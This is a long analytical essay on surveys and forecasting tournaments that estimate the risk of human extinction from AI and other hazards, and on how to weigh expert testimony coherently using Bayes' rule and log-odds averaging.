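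Some surveys count outcomes far less severe than extinction as "catastrophic." *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025, who judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had a more than 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes by 2030. A million deaths or $100 billion in losses was enough to count as catastrophic, and a severe cyberattack could cause losses on that scale without threatening the species.

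The Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the 2022 tournament, runs a panel of AI experts and forecasters called LEAP. In late spring 2026 the institute asked about an AI catastrophe that would kill at least 10% of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a *Bloomberg* article (2026). Even a high estimate of that risk would not be an estimate of extinction risk. The institute also tracks the accuracy of its panel's forecasts, which AI Impacts cannot yet do for most of its respondents' predictions.

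### The researchers who didn't reply

If worried researchers are more willing to fill in a survey about the future of AI, the results exaggerate how worried the field is. Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend), worked through an example in an online discussion, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*. Suppose that researchers who give at least a 10% chance to extinction or something similar are three times as likely to reply as everyone else. If x is their true share of the field, their share of the replies is

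3x / (3x + (1 − x)).

For this to equal the survey's figure of roughly 40%, x must be about 18%, which Christiano rounds to 20%. Under the same assumption, the median on the five-outcome question would drop below 5%.

AI Impacts considers a bias of that size very unlikely. Its invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" without mentioning risk, and it offered payment so that people without a special interest would also take part. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the final page, so few people quit at the extinction questions. Only 10.3% said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Respondents who had given the subject little or no thought gave the same median estimate, 5%, as the whole group.

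This last result is good evidence that AI safety enthusiasts did not produce the headline figure, but it doesn't show what the 85% who didn't respond would have said. Some may have ignored the invitation because they think forecasting human-level AI is silly, and they may have a low opinion of extinction warnings for the same reason. In 2024 AI Impacts asked people who had declined the survey for their reasons. Two of the twelve who gave reasons wanted to avoid consequences they expected from such research, but twelve answers are too few to support any conclusion about thousands of people.

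AI Impacts also looked up details of people who had not replied in 2023. Women took part at about two thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People with a first degree from an Asian university also replied less often, but those who did gave higher estimates of the risk. These biases look small and would shift the estimated risk in opposite directions. A threefold difference in response rates between worried and unworried researchers seems unlikely given this evidence, but a smaller one would be hard to detect.

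### Worries and probabilities

A University College London (UCL) survey of over 4,000 AI researchers in more than 90 countries got what sounds like the opposite result. Respondents answered the question "What worries you most about AI?" in their own words. Karanam describes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* how she and her colleagues sorted 3,718 answers by hand. Only 3.4% mentioned existential risk, compared with 10.6% for malicious use, 9.9% for misuse, 8.8% for misinformation and 7.1% for jobs.

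The 3.4% leaves out some related answers. Another 4% of answers were about aligning or controlling AI, and 1% were about people losing their agency or sense of meaning. AI Impacts would count at least some of these as fears of human disempowerment. The three groups total at most 8.4%, since one answer could fall into more than one group. The UCL sample may also be less representative than the AI Impacts one. AI Impacts criticises a 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, which judging by its size is apparently the UCL survey, for its 4% response rate.

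A better sample would probably still produce a low figure, because the UCL team measured what concerned respondents most rather than how likely they thought a catastrophe was. A homeowner can worry most about damp and still think there is a 1% chance that her house will burn down. The AI Impacts surveys show the same pattern within one sample. In 2023, 86% of those asked said that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other scenario on the list. In 2024, 83% said so, while only 46% and 43% said the same of the two scenarios about powerful AI with the wrong goals, as Portfolio.hu reports. These researchers ranked their concerns much as the UCL respondents did, but their median estimates of the chance of catastrophe were still 5% or 10%.

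The UCL result raises some doubt about how seriously researchers mean their probabilities. One might expect a person who believed there was a 10% chance of humanity's end to name that danger first. Grace and colleagues also found that 55% of respondents thought people's concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. Perhaps many respondents give a number when asked but don't firmly believe it. They may also worry more about harms they can already see, as people do with other dangers. Karanam's figures give a reader reason to trust AI researchers who say that misuse deserves more attention, but she can't use them to decide whether her credence in extinction should be 0.1% or 10%.

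### Who counts as an AI expert?

Anyone who has published at one of AI Impacts' chosen conferences or in its chosen journal is eligible for its surveys. This clear rule prevents the organisers from picking people whose views they like, but it also includes specialists in fields such as computer vision who may know little about how an AI system could escape human control. Grace and colleagues accept that their respondents are experts in AI research but may lack forecasting skill and knowledge of the non-technical factors that affect AI's future, and they treat the answers as one piece of evidence. Seniority made little difference to the estimates in 2023, so restricting the group to experienced researchers would not have changed the result much.

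Surveying only safety researchers would show more concern about catastrophic risks from AI. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field emailed about 1,090 people in AI and received 111 responses, mostly from academics. He asked them to rate the claim that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, from 1 for strong disagreement to 5 for strong agreement. The safety researchers averaged 1.57, the academics 3.27 and those in industry 3.57. Only about ten of the respondents were safety researchers, and most of those had come through an AI safety fellowship in Cambridge. Safety researchers know the arguments best, but worry may have drawn them to the field.

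Field also asked how well respondents knew certain terms from the safety literature. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as protecting themselves. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. The least concerned respondents were the least familiar with such terms. Among those who knew "scalable oversight", which means supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others.

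Field suspects that ignorance explains much of the scepticism, because people dismiss arguments they have never read. But the causation could also run the other way, since someone already worried about AI will read more about it and learn the vocabulary. People who can explain "Mercury retrograde" are probably more likely than average to believe in astrology, but this is no evidence that astrology works. Field's data can't separate the two explanations, and he admits that his survey may have attracted people interested in safety.

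Evidence from two surveys weakens the ignorance explanation. Field had his respondents read a short passage, either a warning about AI or other technologies or a news article for comparison, and their views hardly changed. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but one would expect a clearer change if unfamiliarity were the main cause. Familiarity with "instrumental convergence" was also only weakly correlated with rejecting the claim that the risks are overstated (0.23, or about 5% of the variation in answers). In the much larger AI Impacts sample, people who had thought a lot about the subject gave only slightly higher estimates than those who had not.

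The staff of the companies that build the most advanced systems are another possible group of experts. The fourth survey probably under-represents them, because AI Impacts draws its names from conferences where those companies now publish less. Palisade Research, a non-profit, interviewed twelve present and former employees. SMARTmania reports that one of them, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about a half, and that another, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, puts it at 10% or more. But Palisade found people through its own contacts and acknowledges that members of safety teams are over-represented, so the interviews show that some well-informed insiders are very worried but not what a typical employee thinks.

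Other groups have given lower or more divided answers. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers in which the median estimate for extremely bad outcomes was 2%. They also cite a 2022 survey of computational linguists in which 36% found it plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war, though only 327 of 6,323 researchers took part. The surveys differ in date and wording as well as in the respondents' expertise, so the choice of whom to count as an expert can't explain all of the gaps between their results.

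### The 2023 statement and the International AI Safety Report

The 2023 extinction statement shows that many prominent researchers think AI deserves the same kind of priority as pandemics and nuclear war. It can't show what share of the field agrees, because its organisers collected signatures from supporters and nobody counted those who would have refused. The AI Impacts surveys are more useful for that. In 2023, 70% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research higher priority, as did 72% in 2024. These are solid majorities for a claim similar to the statement's, but they are well short of the near-unanimity among climate scientists about the cause of warming. There was also no majority on what to do. In 2024, 34% of respondents said that faster progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% preferred slower progress and 29% the current speed, according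 to Portfolio.hu.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report looks more like an IPCC assessment. A large international group of experts reviewed the evidence on what general-purpose AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how people might manage them. The report treats loss of control as a serious possibility, so a reader who defers to it has good reason to take the danger seriously. But it records that experts disagree about how likely loss of control is, and it gives no agreed probability of extinction. Its chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, signed the 2023 statement and has given his own judgement that the present course is "playing Russian roulette with humanity", as International Business Times Australia reports.

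## What happens when the same forecasters judge several hazards?

The surveys of AI researchers covered only AI, so they can't show whether people who fear AI fear other hazards as much. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the same people judged several hazards. Experts gave much higher estimates than superforecasters for both AI and nuclear war, and the two groups' estimates were little closer after four months of argument.

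### How the tournament worked

*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview with the institute's research director. Karger and the psychologist Philip Tetlock planned the tournament because they could find no systematic estimates covering all the main hazards. Many people quoted *The Precipice* (2020), in which the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gave his own figure for each hazard, including those outside his field.

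The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or biological threats. A post that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute swaps the two totals, but that must be a mistake, because it also lists answers from 88 superforecasters. The organisers wanted more experts on the subjects with more questions, so about 30 experts answered the main AI questions, while only about ten specialised in nuclear risk.

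The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had four stages. Participants first made their forecasts in private. Superforecasters then discussed the questions online in teams with other superforecasters, and experts did the same with experts from all the fields. In the third stage, the organisers merged these into mixed teams of superforecasters and experts. In the fourth, each team looked at the other teams' forecasts. People could revise their own forecasts at every stage.

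The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people remaining alive. Its extinction question was therefore narrower than the AI Impacts question, which also covered permanent disempowerment. Karger lists climate change among the hazards the tournament covered, but Hadshar's table of results has no estimate for a catastrophe or extinction caused by it, so the tournament doesn't supply the climate figure missing from the comparison with AI. The five-year limit would also have suited climate change badly, since warming could kill a great many people over a century without killing a tenth of humanity within any five-year period.

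The organisers set money aside for bonuses in 2024 and 2030 to reward accuracy on short-run questions. They used a proper scoring rule, under which people get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. One common rule of this kind gives a forecaster who assigns an event probability p a penalty of (1 − p)² if it happens and p² if it doesn't. Someone who believes the chance is 30% expects a penalty of 0.21 if she says 30%, but 0.25 if she says 10%.

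The organisers could not reward participants in 2100 for correctly predicting extinction, so on the long-run questions they also asked participants to predict what the superforecasters and the experts would say. They rewarded the most accurate of these predictions. The institute's researchers had some evidence that this works. In an experiment with 1,500 members of the public, people paid for accurately predicting superforecasters' answers did about as well on ordinary questions as people paid for being right, and both groups did better than people with no such incentive. However, the tournament's main results are participants' own beliefs about each hazard, for which they received no reward.

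### The estimates for each hazard

The table gives median estimates of extinction and catastrophe by 2100, alongside Ord's estimates of existential catastrophe by 2120. For AI and nuclear war, the experts are specialists in that hazard. The pathogen figures come from a separate survey after the tournament, because the institute's funders were concerned that discussing such risks could spread dangerous information. These figures cover only superforecasters.

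| Hazard | Extinction, experts | Extinction, superforecasters | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Existential catastrophe, Ord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All causes | 6% | 1% | 9% | 17% |
| AI | 3% | 0.38% | 2.13% | 10% |
| Nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 4% | 0.1% |
| Engineered pathogens | – | 0.01% | 0.8% | 3.3% |
| Natural pathogens | – | 0.0018% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Other natural causes, such as asteroids | 0.004% | 0.0043% | 0.05% | 0.01% |

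Experts put the chance of extinction from AI about eight times higher than superforecasters did, and the chance of extinction from nuclear war about seven times higher, so the gap is not limited to AI. The groups were much closer in percentage points on nuclear war, but only because both thought nuclear extinction unlikely. They differed less in relative terms on catastrophes. Experts gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause, roughly twice the superforecasters' figure. AI experts gave a 12% chance of a catastrophe from AI.

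The two groups agreed almost exactly about asteroids and other natural causes. Karger takes this as evidence that experts are not more pessimistic about everything. It also fits Alexander's observation that the groups agreed where there was plenty of past data. But the agreement is only weak evidence that the two groups judge equally well, since both may have looked up the same published rates of asteroid impacts.

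Superforecasters thought nuclear war almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but AI about five times as likely to cause extinction. Someone who cites their 0.38% estimate for extinction from AI as a reason to ignore that risk has even more reason to ignore extinction from nuclear war. Yet when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risks, the superforecasters and the experts both gave the largest share to AI.

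The tournament's estimates for the near future are far below those in recent headlines. AI experts gave a 1.1% chance of extinction from AI by 2050, and superforecasters gave 0.03%. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a decade is about ten times the experts' figure and covers a much shorter period. But the participants stopped revising their forecasts a month before ChatGPT's release, and some may have changed their minds since.

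Ord's estimates differ from the superforecasters' mostly on new technologies. His estimate is 26 times theirs for AI and 330 times theirs for engineered pathogens, but only slightly higher for nuclear war. Ord considers AI 100 times as dangerous as nuclear war, while the superforecasters consider it five times as dangerous. Hadshar's claim that they agree about the relative sizes of the risks from AI, nuclear war and natural causes is therefore roughly true only of nuclear war and natural causes. Ord and the superforecasters also disagree about whether engineered pathogens or nuclear war is the greater threat.

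Some of the difference comes from Ord's definition, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes disasters that leave many people alive. That could matter a lot for AI, which might permanently disempower people without killing them. The definition probably explains less of the 330-fold difference on engineered pathogens. The extra twenty years in Ord's forecast matter even less.

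### A general outlook on risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear war. Part of each estimate may therefore reflect how fragile the forecaster thinks the world is, as well as what she knows about the hazard. Karger suggests that people worried about AI might also think the world came close to nuclear disaster during the Cold War, a disagreement more about history and politics than about computers.

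Suppose a person's estimate for each hazard is g × h, where g is her general pessimism and h is her judgement of that particular hazard. Ann gives AI 10% and nuclear war 2%, while Ben gives them 1% and 0.2%. They disagree tenfold about both hazards, but each thinks AI is five times as dangerous as nuclear war. Dividing one of a person's estimates by the other cancels g, so her ranking of the hazards can be more informative than either number.

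This helps with the superforecasters, who all judged both hazards. The median AI specialist's estimate of the risk from AI was also about five times the median nuclear specialist's estimate of the risk from nuclear war, but these are different groups, so their general pessimism may not cancel out. A reader who trusts nuclear experts but dismisses AI experts as gloomy by temperament would need evidence that the AI experts are gloomier. The tournament provides little evidence of this, since nuclear experts' estimates were almost as far above the superforecasters' as AI experts' estimates were.

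The correlation may also reflect reasonable judgments about how the hazards are linked. If AI makes it easier to design a pathogen, or if competition over AI leads to war, someone who expects rapid progress in AI should raise her estimates for all of these hazards. Karger says the tournament's results cannot show whether the correlation comes from such links or from general optimism or pessimism.

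### Four months of argument

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither the experts nor the superforecasters materially changed the other group's views. The organisers had hoped that experts' knowledge and superforecasters' skill with probabilities would produce estimates that both groups could accept. They offered prizes for arguments that teammates found useful, and participants wrote more than five million words explaining their forecasts.

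The experts' median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap roughly halved in percentage points, but the experts' estimate was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Karger doesn't put much weight on the change. News during those months could have reassured the experts, and far more experts than superforecasters dropped out.

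Some of the debates made no progress. In one that Karger remembers, an expert based a forecast on Ord's *The Precipice*, and a superforecaster objected that this was merely one philosopher's opinion. The objection has some force for anyone comparing these sources, because if experts took their numbers from Ord, their agreement with him is not independent support for his view.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that participants looked for evidence that supported what they already believed, especially on questions about a future too distant for anyone to prove them wrong. They note that people who strongly believed in AI risk gave extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. Someone who honestly expects AI to become dangerous only after several decades would also forecast this way. It is harder to find an unbiased reason why the same people also overestimated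 other participants' long-range estimates of AI risk, since they had months to learn what those participants thought. But the superforecasters changed their forecasts even less than the experts did, and stubbornness could explain that just as well.

The format may also have been at fault. One participant, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, said that replies often took more than a week, and by then he had forgotten his own reasoning. He also said that his teammates were a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another participant thought that sorting people into experts and superforecasters at the start had encouraged tribal loyalty.

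The institute tested whether closer engagement would help. Josh Rosenberg, one of the tournament's organisers, led a project that brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics for about eight weeks of online discussion and video calls. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the typical worried participant 30. At the start, the median worried participant gave a 25% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median sceptic 0.1%. By the end, the two sides largely understood each other's arguments but had hardly changed their estimates.

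Rosenberg's group also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might settle the dispute. Participants estimated how much each possible answer would change their minds, and they expected even the best question to close only about one point of the 25-point gap. Yet both sides gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. When asked about a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, including the death of half of humanity, the worried group gave 40% and the sceptics 30%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about when AI would become dangerous.

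The superforecasters and the AI experts tried to persuade each other, and neither group succeeded. A reader therefore can't justify selective trust by assuming that good forecasters would soon talk the AI experts out of their fears, nor can an AI expert say that sceptics merely haven't heard the arguments.

### Percentages and odds

The institute also surveyed several hundred members of the public, whose initial answers were much like those of the tournament's participants. Their median estimates were 2% for extinction from AI by 2100 and 5% for extinction from any cause. When the organisers asked for odds instead of percentages and gave a list of rare events for comparison, the medians fell to 1 in 30 million for AI and 1 in 15 million for all causes, which are 600,000 and 750,000 times lower.

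The new answers are not necessarily better. In a follow-up, the organisers removed the rarest events from the list, and several people chose the lowest probability still on it. They may have meant only that extinction was very unlikely, and picked a number to express that. People can make the opposite mistake with percentages. Karger mentions Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who described herself as an optimist about extinction from AI but put the chance at about 15%.

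A comparison with a known risk can also improve an estimate. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the odds that an American would die of a bee or wasp sting. She first guessed less than 1 in a million. After he told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. The true figure is about 1 in 50,000. She knew that stings and lightning were similar sorts of accident and could reason about which was more common, but the lightning figure would be much less useful for estimating the risk from AI.

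When Karger gave the interview, nobody had repeated the public experiment with experts or superforecasters. A Forecasting Research Institute employee, speaking for himself in the comments on the institute's announcement, expected a smaller effect among them because most experts had already formed careful views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. A critic replied that an effect a thousand times smaller would still change the estimates enormously. If the wording lowered the experts' answers even a hundredfold, their 3% for AI would become 0.03%.

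This is a good reason to distrust the exact size of any extinction estimate, not just estimates for AI. In the public survey, the estimate for all causes fell by about as much as the estimate for AI. Estimates of nuclear extinction also depend on people's ability to tell one small probability from another. The IPCC's range for climate sensitivity is instead based on measurements and several lines of physical evidence.

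### The 2025 accuracy check

Before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback comes slowly and short-run questions may reveal little about distant outcomes. Scoring rules are also nearly useless for very small probabilities. Under the squared penalty described above, someone who gives a 1% chance to a disaster that never happens loses only 0.0001 points more than someone who gives it one in a million.

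By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares them with the forecasts. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, and superforecasters underestimated it more. Four of the questions were about AI's performance on difficult tests, and the table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome of each.

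| AI outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

On each of the four questions, the experts gave the actual outcome two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. All four outcomes depended on how quickly AI would improve, so a single correct hunch about that could explain the experts' advantage on every question. The results therefore favour the experts by odds much closer to 2 or 4 to 1 than to about 65 to 1, the figure we would get by multiplying the four ratios as if the questions were independent.

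The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did on both AI and climate technology, but only AI progressed quickly. Their better results on AI may therefore reflect general optimism about technology as well as knowledge of AI.

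Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were about equally accurate, and both groups did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat either of two simple rules, predicting no change or predicting that current trends would continue. Many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and such rules do well on both. The median of the participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but it did not beat trend extrapolation either.

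The institute found no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of existential risk. Those who foresaw the progress in AI were no more likely to put the chance of extinction at 5% than at 0.05%.

Superforecasters' record is the main argument for trusting them over experts about AI, and the accuracy check weakens that argument. Their record comes mostly from questions about politics and economics over a year or two, and on AI they did worse than the experts. Scott Alexander didn't move all the way to the tournament's figures because he had heard that many superforecasters considered recent progress hype, and the check supports that reason too. But it doesn't directly support the experts' 3%, because someone who correctly predicts that AI will win a mathematics medal can still be wrong about whether it will kill everyone.

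The superforecasters' conditional estimates also support this. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that AI able to replace human labour cheaply existed by 2070. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters who replied raised their estimate of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. So even if the superforecasters had badly misjudged the speed of progress and corrected for it, their estimate would still have been well below the experts'. Most of the remaining disagreement is about what such AI would do and whether people could control it, which the resolved questions didn't test.

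### Who the experts were

Critics of the tournament have focused on its experts. The organisers invited people from universities, companies and think tanks, and asked their professional contacts to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied. Two analysts used publications and work history to judge whether each applicant was an expert, and a third settled disagreements. Karger acknowledges that the result was a convenience sample of people willing to spend four months on the project, and that they may have been younger than the experts most people imagine. He thinks AI Impacts has an advantage in starting from a clearly defined list of authors.

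About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members consider AI one of the gravest dangers. If the movement attracts people who are already worried about AI, or makes people worried, the tournament's results exaggerate the difference between AI experts and everyone else. This explanation works less well for nuclear war. Ord, who helped found the movement, put existential catastrophe from nuclear war at 0.1%, while the tournament's nuclear experts put extinction alone at more than five times that.

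Karger's main reply is that the experts' estimates resemble those in earlier academic surveys. He also sees reasons for bias in the other direction. The most worried experts may have been too busy trying to prevent disasters to join a forecasting contest. Three superforecasters told him they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were simply wrong about the risks, so those who did take part may have been more worried than superforecasters in general.

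Just over half of the experts dropped out, but only 19% of the superforecasters did. Karger calls this a serious problem for measuring how much people changed their minds. He is less concerned about the final medians, because those who stayed hardly changed their forecasts and he thinks those who left would not have changed much either. This is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out that the people who stayed already differed in their views from those who left.

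Participants also complained that others put in little effort. Karger, who followed the discussions as they happened, found some excellent, while others felt like "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". He points out that one can always ask for more effort, and believes no earlier study had persuaded experts to spend so long on these questions.

Even people who accept these criticisms have few better figures to use. Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), a study of whether faster scientific progress is worth the biological dangers it may bring, uses the tournament as the "gold standard" for estimating such dangers. Clancy's results change a great deal depending on whether he uses the experts' forecasts or the superforecasters'. In such cases, Karger advises trying both and being much less confident in any conclusion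 that only one set of forecasts supports.

The institute designed its later studies of single hazards differently. For a study of nuclear risk, it set out to survey 100 experts, about ten times the number of nuclear specialists in the tournament, and used a questionnaire instead of months of debate so that fewer would drop out. It has also assembled panels of experts and skilled forecasters to estimate how much AI language models add to biological risk. Larger groups of specialists should give steadier estimates for each hazard. But if each group judges only its own hazard, nobody can tell whether its members would have been just as pessimistic about the others.

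## Which patterns of trust are incoherent, and which are only different?

A person can trust climate scientists a great deal and AI researchers very little without breaking any rule of probability. But a person can also arrive at that pattern through reasoning that does break those rules, or by applying a standard to one field and not to the other. People who call it inconsistent to trust experts selectively often mean one of these faults, but sometimes they only mean that the person is wrong about AI or about the climate.

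### Coherence, consistency and accuracy

Credences are probabilistically coherent when they obey the axioms of probability: no credence is below 0, a certainty has a credence of 1, and the credence that one of two incompatible things will happen is the sum of the credences in each. So it is incoherent, for example, to think that extinction from AI is more likely than extinction from any cause at all.

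The probability axioms don't determine how much to trust anyone. Suppose a reader assigns a probability of 99% to the claim that humans are causing global warming and 0.1% to the claim that AI will cause extinction this century. To be coherent, she must assign 1% and 99.9% to the denials of those claims, which is easy. A man who assigns 1% to human-caused warming and 30% to extinction from AI is just as coherent.

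Consistency of rule requires a person to judge like cases by the same method. The parity argument relies on this standard. If a low response rate is a reason to ignore a survey of AI researchers, it is also a reason to ignore a survey of earth scientists, unless something else makes up for it in that case. A consistent rule can still produce very unequal trust, just as a teacher who marks every exam by the same scheme can give some pupils an A and others a D.

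Accuracy is how close credences are to the truth. Someone who distrusts all scientists equally is consistent but will be badly wrong about global warming. A person who believes in warming because of a horoscope is right by luck. Nobody can yet check whether a credence in extinction from AI is accurate, so critics of selective deference mostly argue about consistency.

### Expert testimony as evidence

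Bayes' rule describes how a coherent person should respond to an expert's report. In terms of odds, it is

posterior odds = prior odds × P(report, if the claim is true) / P(report, if the claim is false).

The fraction is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much likelier the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. If the ratio is 1, the experts were equally likely to make the report either way, so it is not evidence for or against the claim.

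Suppose the reader starts with even odds on whether humans are causing global warming. She thinks there is a 90% chance that climate scientists would agree almost unanimously if the claim were true, but only a 1% chance if it were false, because contrary evidence would have won many of them over. Their agreement is therefore 90 times as likely if the claim is true, and her credence rises from 50% to about 99%. On extinction from AI, she starts at 0.1%. She thinks there is a 60% chance that researchers' median estimate would be about 5% if AI were going to cause extinction, and a 30% chance if it weren't, because worried people are drawn to the subject and respondents like round numbers. That estimate is only twice as likely if AI is going to cause extinction, so her credence rises to about 0.2%.

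She used the same rule both times. Her likelihoods may be wrong, and someone who makes the parity argument should say that they are. But that is a dispute about how reliable AI researchers are, and pointing out that she trusts one field more than the other does not settle it.

Two people can also trust experts equally and reach very different conclusions. Suppose both think the researchers' warnings are 50 times more likely if AI will cause extinction than if it won't. If one starts with a 0.1% credence in extinction from AI and the other with 10%, the warnings should raise the first to about 4.8% and the second to about 85%. A critic who sees only their final credences might accuse the first of ignoring the experts, though both gave the warnings the same weight.

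In the example above, the warnings are strong evidence, but the person who began at 0.1% should still think there is about a 95% chance that AI will not cause extinction. It would be a mistake to conclude that AI is unlikely to be harmless just because so many researchers would be unlikely to worry if it were harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* discusses the courtroom version of this mistake, the prosecutor's fallacy, which confuses the probability of the evidence if the defendant is innocent with the probability that he is innocent given the evidence.

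She also shouldn't multiply the ratio again for each new signatory of a statement. If every researcher's worry had a ratio of only 1.1 and she treated a thousand of them as independent, the combined ratio would have more than 40 digits. Researchers read the same papers and talk to one another, so the thousandth tells her little that the first few didn't. Climate scientists also share papers and data, which is why the evidence for warming depends on measurements and physics, not only on a head count.

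### A simpler rule for giving weight

Few people can say how likely a report would be if a claim were false. A rougher method is to move some fraction of the way from one's own credence to the expert's. The fraction is the weight, w, and it is best to apply it to the logarithm of the odds:

logit(new) = (1 − w) × logit(own) + w × logit(expert), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

If the reader's own credence is 0.1%, its logit is about −6.91. The logit of the experts' 5% is about −2.94. With w = 0.8, her new logit is about −3.7, which corresponds to a credence of 2.3%. The table shows her new credence for several weights, along with the likelihood ratio that would produce the same change by Bayes' rule.

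| Weight | New credence | Equivalent likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.22% | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.72% | 7.3 |
| 0.8 | 2.3% | 24 |
| 1 | 5% | 53 |

Two readers with the same starting credence, the same experts and the same rule can therefore differ tenfold, at 0.22% and 2.3%, without either making an arithmetic mistake. To settle their disagreement, they need to look at what could justify a weight of 0.2 or 0.8, such as a field's record of tested predictions.

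Ordinary averaging would give 1.1% for a weight of 0.2, so an expert given little weight would still raise the reader's credence elevenfold. Averaging in log-odds avoids this by treating a change from 0.1% to 1% as about as large as one from 1% to 9%. The scale also affects how much a person seems to have deferred. Scott Alexander's move towards the tournament's 5% had a weight of 0.3 to 0.5 in percentage points, but only about 0.17 to 0.3 in log-odds.

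### Discounting the unwelcome reports

A reader who plans to weigh experts by whether she likes what they say is breaking a rule of probability, which is that the credence she expects to have after hearing new evidence, on average, should equal her credence now. Suppose she gives extinction from AI a 1% chance and is waiting to hear from a new panel of experts, who she thinks are equally likely to sound alarmed or reassuring. If they are reassuring, she will lower her credence to 0.5%, but if they are alarmed, she will call it hype and stay at 1%. On average she expects to end up at 0.75%, which is below her present credence.

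That is incoherent, because a person's present credence must equal the average of the credences she would have after each possible report, weighted by the probability of that report. If reassurance would take her down to 0.5%, alarm must take her up to 1.5%. A climate sceptic makes the same error when he dismisses every study that confirms the warming as grant-seeking but credits every dissenting study as courageous. He may count a rare dissent as strong evidence, but then each confirmation must move him a little the other way.

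She can coherently give almost no weight to an alarm that she fully expected. If she thinks there is a 90% chance that the panel will sound alarmed whatever the truth is, its alarm might raise her credence only from 1% to 1.1%. But then a reassuring panel would have to lower it to 0.1%. If a person says that AI researchers would issue warnings in any case, but would hardly change her mind if they stopped, she is giving them almost no weight, and should also stop quoting the researchers who think the danger is exaggerated.

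### One defect, two fields

Citing a defect in one field and overlooking it in another is inconsistent, although the axioms don't forbid it. But the same defect can damage one result much more than another, so a consistent person has to work out its effect in each case.

Someone might dismiss the 2023 AI Impacts survey because so few researchers replied, yet quote the 98.7% agreement that Myers and colleagues found among climate experts, even though most of the people they invited didn't reply either. When Paul Christiano corrected for worried researchers being more likely to reply, the share who gave catastrophe at least a 10% chance fell by more than half. If climate experts who accept human causation were likewise three times as likely to reply as those who don't, agreement would still be about 96%. It is consistent to doubt the AI result and accept the climate result despite the low response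 rates, but only after checking how much nonresponse could have changed each one.

She can also go wrong by accepting a group's number and rejecting what it implies. In the 2022 tournament, AI specialists gave a median of 3% for extinction from AI by 2100, while superforecasters gave 1% for extinction from all causes. Each figure comes from respectable forecasters, but believing both is incoherent, because extinction from AI can't be more likely than extinction from any cause. Someone who takes each figure from whichever group seems most authoritative can make this mistake without noticing.

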